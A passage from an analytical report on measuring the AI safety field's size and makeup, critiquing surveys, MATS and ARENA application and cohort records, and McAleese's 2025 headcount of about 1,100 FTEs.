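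A sample with many newcomers could also be accurate, if the field has many newcomers. About 60% of the respondents had been involved for less than two years. If nobody had left, the field would have had to grow to two and a half times its size in two years, or by about 58% a year. If a third of the earlier researchers had left, growth of about 29% a year would be enough. A reliable headcount showing slower growth than that would support the critic.

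The mix of new and experienced researchers could also affect the gender ratio. MATS had told the company that women made up a rising share of MATS applicants, and asked whether the survey's experienced researchers were more heavily male than its newcomers. The company found no major differences overall. The ratio was about five men per woman when the company split the sample at six months of experience, about eight at one year, and about nine at the other cutoffs.

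It is unclear from the reply which side of each cutoff the ratios describe, but given the question, they probably describe the newer group. Five men per woman would make women 17% of the newest researchers. Only about 31 respondents had a year's experience or less, so at that ratio, at most about five women had under six months' experience. One or two more men answering would have changed the result noticeably. The figures are consistent with either a recent influx of women or no change.

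The repository *alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymized answers to both surveys and the code for AE Studio's analysis tool, so readers can divide the sample differently and check the results. AE Studio says that stricter rules about whom to include did not significantly affect its main results. Removing unfunded respondents or newcomers would address the complaint about junior people, but not the absence of researchers who didn't take the survey.

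### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The respondents to a February 2026 survey were more senior. They were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also organizes the main effective altruism conferences. The organizers describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to make their answers public.

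*Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes how CEA chose guests for an earlier edition. Eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how much they could help other attendees. The organizers also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known in the community. They planned for about 160 attendees, including grantmakers and others who worked on existential risk indirectly. Labenz and Thomson wanted a mix of people who would form useful connections, and said explicitly that they were not trying to gather those doing the most valuable work. CEA may have used different criteria in 2026, but a guest list chosen this way is not a list of the field's leaders, let alone a sample of its workforce.

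The organizers asked respondents how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100 (the median answer was 25%), when they expected artificial general intelligence to arrive (the median was 2033) and where the community should direct its resources. The published results include no figures for gender, age, nationality, location, education or employer. The main subgroups they compare are people who expect artificial general intelligence by 2032 and people who expect it later.

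Even if the organizers had asked about gender, the data would have covered only the attendees who answered and agreed to publication. The organizers acknowledge that asking for consent to publish added a bias beyond the one from the selection of attendees.

One commenter objected that the organizers had mostly invited people with views typical of "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". (Constellation and Trajan House are shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford, respectively.) He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups outside that circle, including academic machine learning researchers, people around MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were reasonably well represented at the event.

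One of the organizers agreed that the event drew people with a particular outlook, since its subject was existential risk. He disputed that essays circulated before the summit had steered the answers, and thought many attendees had responded before reading them. For demographic questions, the invitations are the bigger problem. Essays can change people's opinions about AI takeover, but inviting people through a few offices and networks can change the mix of ages and nationalities in the sample.

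### Surveys of opinion since 2021

Two surveys from 2021 used invitation lists and reached researchers at major safety organizations. For the first, a MIRI employee sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people in May. He contacted MIRI's researchers and some former OpenAI staff himself. At OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he asked a representative to forward the survey to everyone who worked on long-term AI topics.

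He got 44 answers, a response rate of about 38%. The rate is imprecise because two representatives estimated their number of recipients. One gave the number from memory. The other posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many people that was.

The survey had boxes for technical safety research and for governance or strategy research, and an optional space for the respondent's employer. Seventeen of the 44 respondents left the employer space blank, and nobody named DeepMind. Answers differed greatly between employers. On average, respondents from MIRI put the risk that AI systems would fail to do what their deployers intended, with drastic losses for the future, at 80%, while those from OpenAI put it at about 21%.

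A second team surveyed 75 researchers at an overlapping but longer list of organizations and published at about the same time. Its respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, while the median answer to the first survey's question about unintended behavior was 30%. The second team's question covered more kinds of catastrophe, so the median should have been higher. One member of that team suggested that wording, chance and the makeup of the samples could explain the difference. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the second.

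The episode shows why survey organizers interested only in beliefs should still ask respondents about their backgrounds. If opinion varies this much by employer, a change in the average may only mean that different people replied. Opinion could also vary by age, country or gender, but nobody can check this unless surveys ask about them.

Other surveys of the period targeted people who might enter the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers several of them. AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, distributed its survey as widely as it could in early 2021. A team member later estimated, from the timing of the responses, that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. On one question, 89 respondents were in industry and 31 in academia. Those numbers mainly reflect who follows Miles's channel, and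 many respondents wanted to work on AI safety but did not yet do so.

AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, announced its survey on LessWrong and received 61 responses. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that most respondents intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. For a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in general, the analysis does use background information, including years of experience and the continent where respondents attended university. But it uses this information to explain their opinions about AI risk, and most of them did not work on safety.

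Some demographic data remain unpublished. In a comment on that analysis, the organizers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, offered to privately share anonymized data from a demographic survey of participants.

Interviews can reach senior people who would ignore a web form, but the interviewer has to choose them. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer chose people for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and how easily he could reach them. He approached members of MIRI, but none were available. Seeking variety is a sensible way to collect arguments, but it overrepresents unusual people, so the sample is a poor measure of the population.

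Another researcher emailed 1,090 people with at least a year's postgraduate experience in machine learning or at least one accepted paper. He found most of them through their papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 110 people (10%) answered. Only some of them are safety researchers, because he wanted to compare safety researchers with other AI researchers and engineers.

The newest surveys still focus on opinion. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh polled a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" and then opened the polls to forum readers (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, 2026). The panel included Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Jeff Sebo of New York University. Some of the 14 might not count as alignment researchers under a definition based on employer or full-time technical work.

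In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes, and they believe theirs is the largest such survey. The sample is more than 30 times the size of AE Studio's alignment sample, but it covers AI researchers in general, so its overall figures cannot be used to describe people who work on safety.

The table sets out the surveys that included people working on AI safety or hoping to. A dash means that no number is available.

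| Survey | Sampling frame or channel | Invited | Answered | Information about respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | Open link, widely shared | Unknowable | At least 120 | Industry or academia |
| MIRI employee's survey, 2021 | Staff of six organizations and former OpenAI staff | About 117 | 44 | Employer, type of research |
| Second survey of risk estimates, 2021 | Staff of a longer list of organizations and recommended individuals | – | 75 | Employer |
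| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Announcement on LessWrong | Unknowable | 61 | Career plans |
| AE Studio, alignment survey, 2024 | Forum posts | Unknowable | About 125 | Gender, age, politics, experience, role, funding, employer |
| AE Studio, EA survey, 2024 | Forum posts | Unknowable | About 250 | Gender, age, politics, experience, cause |
| Email survey of AI experts | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | About 110 | Type of expert |
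| Summit survey, 2026 | Attendees of one event | – | 59 published | None published |
| Brazilek and colleagues, 2026 | Panel, then open polls | – | 14 on the panel | Names and affiliations of some panelists |

Most of these surveys were designed to find out what people believe or what help they need. AE Studio's alignment survey is the only one in the table with a published gender ratio for people working on alignment, and none of the later ones repeats its demographic questions. The field's best-known direct figure, nine men for every woman, is therefore based on about 12 women who answered a forum post in early 2024.

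Leaving such questions out is defensible because a short form gets more answers and, in a small field, a few personal details can identify someone. If five people from MIRI answer a survey and the organizer publishes each person's employer, age and gender with their estimate of extinction risk, colleagues will recognize them. Publishing only totals for each trait would remove most of that danger. The organizers of an invitation-only event could also ask every guest for a few details at registration and publish the totals separately from any opinions, which would avoid the low response rates of a later survey. Training programs already collect information this way when people apply.

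## Application and cohort records of training programs

Anyone who wants a place in a training program has to complete its application form, so the records include people who would ignore a survey link on a forum. But the records cover people trying to enter AI safety, so established researchers appear only as mentors, if at all.

Most of the published figures come from MATS, the fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers. ARENA, a five-week course in London on the machine learning skills that safety work requires, also publishes a report on each round.

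### Applicants, participants and mentors

A program can publish figures on its applicants, the people it selects, the participants who attend, its alumni or its mentors, and the results can depend on which group it chooses. For its January 2026 round, ARENA selected 34 people from about 370 applications. Nine of them could not attend, and ARENA gave places to four people it had wanted in earlier rounds, so 29 took part. More than a quarter of the people it selected are missing from its figures on participants. If parents of young children are more likely than others to turn down five weeks in London, the participants will include fewer of them than the selected group did.

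Gender ratios can differ much more between newcomers and mentors. In 2024, after AE Studio reported nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, MATS gave the company the ratios for its Winter 2023–24 program.

| Group | Men per woman | Women among men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4.6 | 18% |
| Scholars | 4 | 20% |
| Mentors | 12 | 8% |

MATS accepted 63 of the 429 people who applied that winter, and it had 23 mentors. About 13 of the scholars (as MATS then called its fellows) and about two of the mentors were therefore women. A third woman among the mentors would have lowered their ratio of men to women to about 7 to 1.

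Mentors are the most senior of these groups and the closest to the established field, but MATS selects them too. For the following winter, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept only 80 scholars. In 2023–24, it favored people who had high ratings from experts it trusted and whose research it expected to reduce catastrophic risk. It saw less value in supporting people who could already get students through a university, so its mentors may underrepresent professors.

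The choice of mentors also affects who becomes a scholar. In 2023–24, MATS mentors set the requirements for their own scholars, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Among 719 people who gave their gender when applying to the next two MATS programs, interest in mechanistic interpretability leaned most toward men, and interest in AI governance leaned most toward women. Interpretability was the subject of 52% of scholars' presentations in Winter 2023–24. MATS could have expected more women among its scholars if it had replaced some interpretability mentors with governance mentors, even if every mentor had kept the same selection criteria.

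### Who wrote the May 2026 analysis

The website *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) has the longest series of figures. It was generated on 10 May 2026 to help plan admissions for that autumn, and uses application data from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and an alumni survey. The website has no named author and is not part of MATS's main site.

The analysis almost certainly came from inside MATS, since outsiders would not have the application forms. A note in MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* mentions that "Sanyu" spotted a fault in one form. According to MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*, he runs the application process. The same note describes a warning as "saved to project memory", a phrase typical of AI coding agents, and other pages list software errors found during the work. An AI agent probably did much of the analysis and writing under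 staff supervision, although this is an inference from the wording.

The authorship matters because the written conclusions sometimes disagree with the tables. The text says mentors gave high ratings to about 25–35% of fellows in each cohort, but the table gives a range of 22% to 40%. The text also says applications have roughly doubled since cohort 7, but the figures show growth by a factor of two and a half. The tables are more reliable because software calculated them directly from the records, though they can still be wrong. Before the analysis began, MATS caught a programming error that would have silently emptied several columns.

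For cohort 10, in summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. A language model screened the initial forms and then graded the remaining applicants' materials. Applicants with the highest scores could apply to streams, MATS's term for individual mentors or groups of mentors. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applicants remaining at each stage.

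| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS received 2,210 completed applications, but seven people had applied twice.

### Women among applicants and those selected

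MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts men, women and nonbinary people among applicants and among those who passed the mentors' review. Its table combines these counts with the total number of applications.

| Cohort | Applications | Gender recorded | Women among these | Passed review, gender recorded | Women among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 878 | 517 | 24.4% | 47 | 14 (30%) |
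| 8 | 1,454 | 845 | 27.0% | 56 | 12 (21%) |
| 9 | 1,296 | 700 | 29.3% | 68 | 21 (31%) |
| 10 | 2,210 | 1,373 | 31.3% | 107 | 30 (28%) |

Measuring the growth in applications from cohort 7 makes it look larger, because cohort 7 had fewer applications than cohort 6, which had 1,184. Measured from cohort 6, the number rose by 87%.

Women's share of applicants with a recorded gender rose in every cohort, by seven percentage points in total. Their share of those who passed fell, rose and fell again, and was slightly lower in cohort 10 than in cohort 7. Across the four cohorts, women were 77 of the 278 people who passed (27.7%), close to their 28.8% share of applicants. They passed at a higher rate than men in cohorts 7 and 9 and at a lower rate in cohorts 8 and 10.

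These numbers are too small to rule out a trend. The 95% confidence interval for cohort 8 runs from 11% to 32%, which includes the results of the other three cohorts. The interval for the change between cohorts 7 and 10 runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 14, so women's share of those selected could have risen as fast as their share of applicants.

MATS also measured passing differently over time, using a substitute measure for cohorts 7 and 8 and a record of the actual decision for cohorts 9 and 10. According to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the selection process changed too: streams reviewed their own applicants in cohorts 7 and 8, MATS added some central review in cohort 9, and it centralized the process in cohort 10.

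A gap between the two trends, if real, could come from differences in which tracks men and women chose rather than from mentors favoring men. Of the 445 applicants to MATS cohort 10 who selected the policy and strategy track, 17 received an offer (3.8%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who selected empirical research (6.4%). Applicants could select several tracks. If women were more likely than men to choose policy, they would have a lower overall chance of an offer even if each track treated men and women identically. MATS could test this by publishing its counts by gender and track together.

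### How much the missing answers matter

The gender counts for cohort 10 omit 837 of the 2,210 applications, and the published confidence intervals do not reflect this gap. If w is the number of women recorded, m the number of applications without a recorded gender and N the total, then the share of women lies between:

w/N and (w + m)/N

The share of women among all applicants to cohort 10 was between 19% (430/2,210) and 57% (1,267/2,210). The same calculation gives 14% to 55% for cohort 7, 16% to 58% for cohort 8 and 16% to 62% for cohort 9. All four ranges overlap heavily, so the records alone do not prove that the share rose.

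The extremes are far-fetched, since they require the applicants with no recorded gender to be all men or all women. Suppose instead that women made up 24.4% of all cohort 7 applicants, as they did of those with a recorded gender. To cancel the trend, women would have to make up only 13% of the 837 cohort 10 applicants with no recorded gender, which is less than half their share among the cohort's other applicants. This could happen if women skipped the question much less often than men, but MATS would have to find some change since cohort 7 to explain why.

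The share of applications with a recorded gender stayed between 54% and 62%, which is some reassurance that the problem of missing answers did not suddenly worsen. But the form field MATS used for gender varied between cohorts, so the kinds of people who left it blank may have changed too. The tables also omit any gender group with fewer than five people.

The uncertainty is probably smaller among people who received offers. If all 107 people who passed and had a recorded gender were among the 126 with offers, then gender is missing for 19, and women received between 24% and 39% of the offers. A program usually has more contact with the people it admits and can ask them again. It could also require an answer to the gender question, with a "prefer not to say" option, which would at least separate people who declined to answer from those who never saw the question.

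MATS has also analyzed race, but warns that many answers are missing for cohort 9 and most groups are too small for precise results.

### Conflicting figures on education

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are gradually becoming less formally qualified because the share with bachelor's degrees is growing and the share with doctorates is shrinking modestly, but its table shows something different. The last column below adds up the published percentages, which total slightly more than 100% for cohort 9 because of rounding.

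| Cohort | Doctorate | Master's degree | Bachelor's degree | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share rose until cohort 9, the opposite of the trend described in the text. It then fell by 20 points in a single cohort, while the unclassified share jumped from almost nothing to 25%.

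This may explain the contradiction. If MATS left out the unclassified applicants when it wrote its conclusion, the bachelor's share would be 47% in cohort 10, up from 35% in cohort 9. But the drop in doctorates could be an error. MATS's software sorts answers into four levels, and it might have failed to recognize the doctoral option if the new application form worded it differently. If all the unclassified applicants belonged in the doctoral group, its share would be 33%, continuing the earlier rise. Only MATS can settle this, by checking the original forms. For now, the figures for cohorts 6 to 9 are more reliable, and they show a pool with more advanced degrees.

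Figures on doctorates also depend on whether they include students. In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, 10% of scholars had a PhD, and 28% either had one or were in a PhD program. Almost half of the cohort were students of some kind, so counting only completed degrees would understate how much education many of them had.

### The ratio for summer 2024

MATS left cohort 6 out of its 2026 gender analysis, saying it had not collected demographic data from those applicants. But in 2024 it gave AE Studio a ratio of 2.6 men per woman for applicants to its Summer 2024 program. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account, confirms that the Summer 2024 program was cohort 6.

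The comparison of research interests covers 719 people who applied to either the Summer 2024 program (cohort 6) or the next one (cohort 7). The 2026 analysis has a recorded gender for 517 applicants to cohort 7. If both counts used the same records, about 200 of the 719 came from cohort 6, or 17% of its 1,184 applications. MATS may have asked only some applicants for their gender, or used a separate optional form whose answers were missing from the file used for the 2026 analysis.

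The counts for cohorts 7 to 10 give 3.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1 men per woman. The Summer 2024 ratio is less reliable because it is drawn from only about a sixth of the applicants. With it included, women's share of the men and women who applied jumps from 18% to 28% in half a year, drops to 25% and then climbs to 32%. Without it, the share rises in every cohort for which there is a figure. In 2024, MATS took the jump to 28% as a sign of a large recent change among people entering the field. The later cohorts suggest that MATS was right about the direction, though the change was probably more gradual.

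### ARENA and AI Safety Camp

ARENA's groups are much smaller than the MATS applicant pool. Ten of the 29 participants in its seventh round were women (34%), compared with six of 27 in its sixth (22%). ARENA calls this a significant change, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 36. Across both rounds, 16 of 56 participants were women (29%), about the same as the share among the people MATS selected. The figures cover only participants, so they do not show whether more women applied or ARENA accepted a larger share of those who did.

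The definitions behind the education figures vary between rounds. The table includes both people who had a doctorate and those working toward one.

| ARENA round | Applications | Participants | Doctorate completed or in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 4 |
| 5, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 11 |
| 6, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 7 |
| 7, January 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 7 |

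For the fourth round, ARENA reported participants' highest completed degrees: 55% had a bachelor's, 34% a master's and 13% a PhD. For the seventh, it also included degrees in progress, and counted nine people at bachelor's level, twelve at master's level and seven at doctoral level. The bachelor's share fell from 55% to 31% partly because of this change, since someone studying for a master's was counted at bachelor's level in the fourth round but at master's level in the seventh.

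ARENA attributed the rise in doctorates in its fifth round to its preference for people who had already engaged seriously with technical AI safety. It had not set out to recruit more PhDs.

ARENA lists the places its participants came from, but not how many came from each. Participants in the fifth round came from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, Georgia, China, the Philippines, India and Singapore. The list for the sixth round included Kenya, Israel, Argentina and South Korea. In a group of fewer than 30 people, one participant can add a country to the list, so even with a long list, most participants could have come from Britain. "Coming from" could mean either a participant's nationality or current home.

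Ages also vary between intakes. The sixth round included an 18-year-old student and a 53-year-old professional, while the vast majority of people in the seventh were in their mid-twenties to early thirties.

AI Safety Camp participants work on projects in online teams. The ninth edition, in 2024, had 159 participants, according to the organization's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The previous eight editions had 251 participants in total, in 74 teams, according to an earlier fundraising appeal by the organization. A profile of all past participants would therefore be weighted heavily toward 2024.

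AI Safety Camp's budget gives indirect evidence of where its participants live. For its tenth edition, the camp budgeted up to $28,000 for stipends for team members in low-income countries, enough for about 25 people at $1,000 each plus a 9% administration fee. The number of participants from these countries could be higher, because only those who say a stipend would help can receive one, or lower, because the $28,000 is a maximum.

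### People who apply more than once

About a quarter of the applicants to MATS cohort 10 had applied before. The form had only a yes-or-no question about this, so it does not show how many times they had applied or to which cohorts. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the two groups.

| Group | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Returning | 567 | 86 (15.2%) |
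| First-time | 1,633 | 102 (6.2%) |

To explain returning applicants' advantage, MATS suggests that people who came close to a place may be more likely to try again, and that a second application may be better than the first. Among applicants to empirical streams who reached the final stage, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers were ranked. MATS describes the advantage as substantially smaller in this group. The ratio does fall, from 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap widens from 9 to 11 percentage points.

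Totals across cohorts overstate the number of people who applied, because some apply more than once. MATS received 5,838 applications for cohorts 7 to 10, but from fewer people. It gives each person an identifier, so it could publish the number of distinct applicants. Repeat applicants do not explain the growth of the pool, since cohort 10 had 1,633 new applicants, nearly twice the total number of applicants to cohort 7.

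Repeat applicants could affect the gender figures. If men who fail to get a place are more likely than women to reapply, women will make up a larger share of newcomers than of the whole pool. Counting first-time applicants separately would show who is newly interested in the field, while the full pool would show who is competing for places.

Some people apply to several programs. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by someone who applied to nine MATS streams and was rejected by eight, having already been turned down by the Astra Fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship. A researcher who added together the applicants to all three programs would count this person three times.

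MATS advises applicants to gain experience through research programs such as SPAR, take introductory courses from BlueDot Impact and learn engineering skills from ARENA's curriculum. It also lists LASR Labs, ERA and more than a dozen other programs. The more applicants follow this advice, the more the programs' records will overlap. If every program reported 30% women, the figures might agree partly because the same people had applied to all of them.

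To remove duplicates, programs would have to compare names or email addresses, which raises privacy problems. They could instead ask applicants which other programs they had applied to in the past year and publish the totals.

### Who can afford to take part

A program's rules exclude some people before they apply. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows had to commit 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, although MATS could reduce this to 20 hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities. Candidates who needed a J-1 visa, the US visa for exchange visitors, could not work part time in the United States but could do so remotely or from Britain. A British parent with a part-time job would therefore have fewer choices than an American in the same position.

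*Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, a paper from the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), describes TARA's 14-week part-time program. The program is meant for professionals and students whom full-time programs exclude because they cannot leave their jobs, studies or families for months. If the program attracts these people, a study limited to full-time fellowships would understate the number of parents and mid-career engineers who want to enter the field.

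Pay also affects who takes part. MATS paid scholars $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 the following winter, and the lower rate allowed it to take about 18 more people. Before choosing that rate, MATS asked alumni what they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part for free. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include people who had not joined because the pay was too low. It had heard of one person who decided not to apply because of the stipend.

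The choice of where to advertise narrows the applicant pool further. ARENA recruits through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety chat channels and its own mailing list because it wants people who already know something about the subject. Many of those people also see invitations to the EA Survey. Application forms avoid some of that survey's non-response problems but, like the survey, have trouble reaching people outside these networks.

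### Surveys of alumni

To learn which participants go on to work in AI safety, training programs have to reach them again later. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46% of alumni from the first four MATS programs answered a survey in early to mid-2024. Of the 72 who answered, 78% were working on alignment. Among all of the approximately 157 alumni, the share could range from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Even 36% is high for a program that also admits students.

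MATS sent out another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its analysis uses 106 of them, from cohort 4 onward, and counts blank answers as "no". Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that the results lean toward engaged and successful alumni.

That warning is sensible, but MATS's publication records allow a partial check. About 78% of the 63 survey respondents from cohorts 5.0 to 7.1 reported publishing since the program. In the records, 73% of the 199 alumni they cover from the same cohorts have at least one publication, so the survey may have overstated the publication rate only slightly. The comparison is rough because the records include papers that appeared after the survey, and the survey figure counts respondents who left the question blank as unpublished.

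The survey's employment figures are much less credible. According to the table, about 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organization and about 86 at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most advanced AI models, so at least 81 people would have to belong to both categories. MATS may have counted safety teams at AI companies as both, but it reports in the text that 50–80% or more of each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, well below most of the figures in the table. A coding error seems likely, and neither total is reliable enough to describe where alumni work.

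The text and table also differ on how the program helped alumni. MATS concludes in the text that alumni named professional connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but the table has 32 mentions of research and technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of connections.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of low survey response rates by using LinkedIn profiles. It analyzes more than 600 alumni who listed their participation in one of several fellowships, but omits people who have no profile or leave the fellowship off it. The author notes that people are much less likely to mention junior programs than prestigious ones, so the data probably understate how many fellows had previously attended an introductory course or camp.

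## Headcounts from staff pages, professional profiles and field maps

A headcount of AI safety organizations can include senior researchers who don't answer surveys or apply for fellowships. But the compiler has to decide which organizations to include and how much of each one's work is about safety.

The 2025 total of about 1,100 FTEs comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. His similar estimate in 2022 was about 400.

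### How McAleese reached 1,100

McAleese worked in four steps:

1. He looked for organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared a list.
2. He visited each organization's website, read its team page and LinkedIn profiles, and looked at what it had published and who was associated with the work.
3. He judged how many FTEs each organization devoted to AI safety. For those that also work on other subjects, he guessed the fraction. He calls the final figures intuitive guesses.
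4. He entered the figures in two tables, technical and non-technical, and added them up.

The result was 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The published tables differ slightly from these totals. The technical table has 66 active entries, and the non-technical one has 45 entries with 489 FTEs.

Many of the figures involved guesswork. Of the 111 active entries in the two tables, 59 are multiples of five, whereas exact counts would produce about 22.

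The total also depends heavily on a few large entries. The UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30) make up 30% of the technical field. The 38 organizations with five FTEs or fewer together contribute only 128. Misjudging the headcount of one AI company could therefore change the total more than missing a dozen of these small groups.

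The technical table also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, the shared office Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which hosts programs and researchers. Many of these people probably run programs and buildings rather than do research. The table puts each organization in only one research category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability and make up a third of that category's total, although Anthropic does other safety research too.

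| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Annual growth between the estimates | Growth rate McAleese fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 604 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |

The two estimates cover different kinds of people. In 2022, McAleese looked up everyone who had written for the AI Alignment Forum over a period of about six months. From this he estimated that about 80 people did technical work outside the listed organizations, including independent researchers and participants in programs such as MATS. The 2025 table has no such group, though it lists two individual researchers by name. Without those 80 people, the technical estimate for 2022 would be about 220, and growth since then would be 40% a year.

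The single fitted rate of 30% for non-technical work also cannot describe the whole period. McAleese fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets larger.

These figures also don't show whether AE Studio's alignment survey attracted too many newcomers. Its sample implied growth of roughly 29% to 58% a year, while McAleese's technical figures give 21%, 26% or 40%, depending on the calculation.

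### What the method does to past years

In 2025, McAleese graphed the field's size since 2010. He had only each organization's present size, so he applied it to every year since the organization's founding. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs in the table, so the graph counts 30 FTEs there in 2010, the year it was founded.

His 2022 model was more realistic. It assumed that an organization started with one person and grew by the same number each year. If an organization began in year s and has F FTEs in year T, its size in year t is:

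N(t) = 1 + (F − 1) × (t − s)/(T − s)

For Google DeepMind in 2015, the linear model gives 1 + 29 × 5/15, or about 11 FTEs instead of 30. The table below applies both models to the full 2025 technical list. Under the linear model, the three organizations that closed in 2024 grow until that year.

| Year | Google DeepMind, constant size | Google DeepMind, linear growth | All technical organizations, constant size | All technical organizations, linear growth |
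|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 30 | 11 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 30 | 13 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 30 | 24 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 604 | 604 |

A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI at the time. McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high and attributed the error to the constant sizes. The linear model's estimate of 25 fits the reader's guess much better.

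Inflated early figures also make growth look slower than it was. Between 2015 and 2025, the constant-size series grows by 27% a year and the linear one by 37%.

The linear model undercounts, most clearly in 2022, when it gives 158 FTEs. McAleese estimated about 220 for organizations at the time. Many organizations had started in 2021 or 2022, and the model gives each of them only one person in its first year. Anthropic, for example, gets one FTE in 2021 and about 11 in 2022. The true number for 2022 probably lies between the two models. Old team pages, which web archives often keep, would be a better source than either model.

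Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old post to over 100 in the new one. He suspected that McAleese kept discovering organizations that had existed for years, in which case the current total might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that he had added organizations and also changed the model. In the table, the new list with the old model gives 34 for 2016, which is under 50, so the change of model is enough to explain the whole revision. The revision is therefore not evidence that the field is larger than 1,100, though it may be.

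### Corrections from readers

Several readers knew organizations on the list well enough to check individual entries.

- A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs. The table has 10.
- A reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The table has 30.
- A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The table has 25 FTEs, so the relevant number would be about six.

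The errors go in both directions, and some will cancel out in the total. Single entries can also be unstable. In 2022, McAleese first put the Leverhulme Centre at 10 FTEs, with a range of 5 to 70, then cut the figure to 5 and later to 4 after a reader objected. Three years later it was 25. The centre may have grown, but most of the change probably comes from a different judgment about which of its researchers count.

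The original technical table mistakenly listed Apart Research, which runs research events, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced both entries with a single one of 30, and the published total for the technical field fell from 620 to 604.

His figures for AI companies are low because he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated the size of these teams from the companies' research agendas and publications. He acknowledged that a company could have many other employees who sometimes work on safety, and that their combined time might be large.

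The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people working on AI safety. In universities, which he knew best, many researchers do the work without using the label or belonging to a listed group. Some employees of AI safety organizations do other work, but he expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. He also named missing groups, such as Chinese institutes that call their work AI safety and American university programs on "responsible AI". Another reader estimated that dozens of organizations were missing.

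McAleese accepted the main point and said he was using staff at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of her time testing models on ordinary benchmarks and part on new alignment methods. The total includes researchers like her only if their employers are on the list.

### Why 80,000 Hours says "a few thousand"

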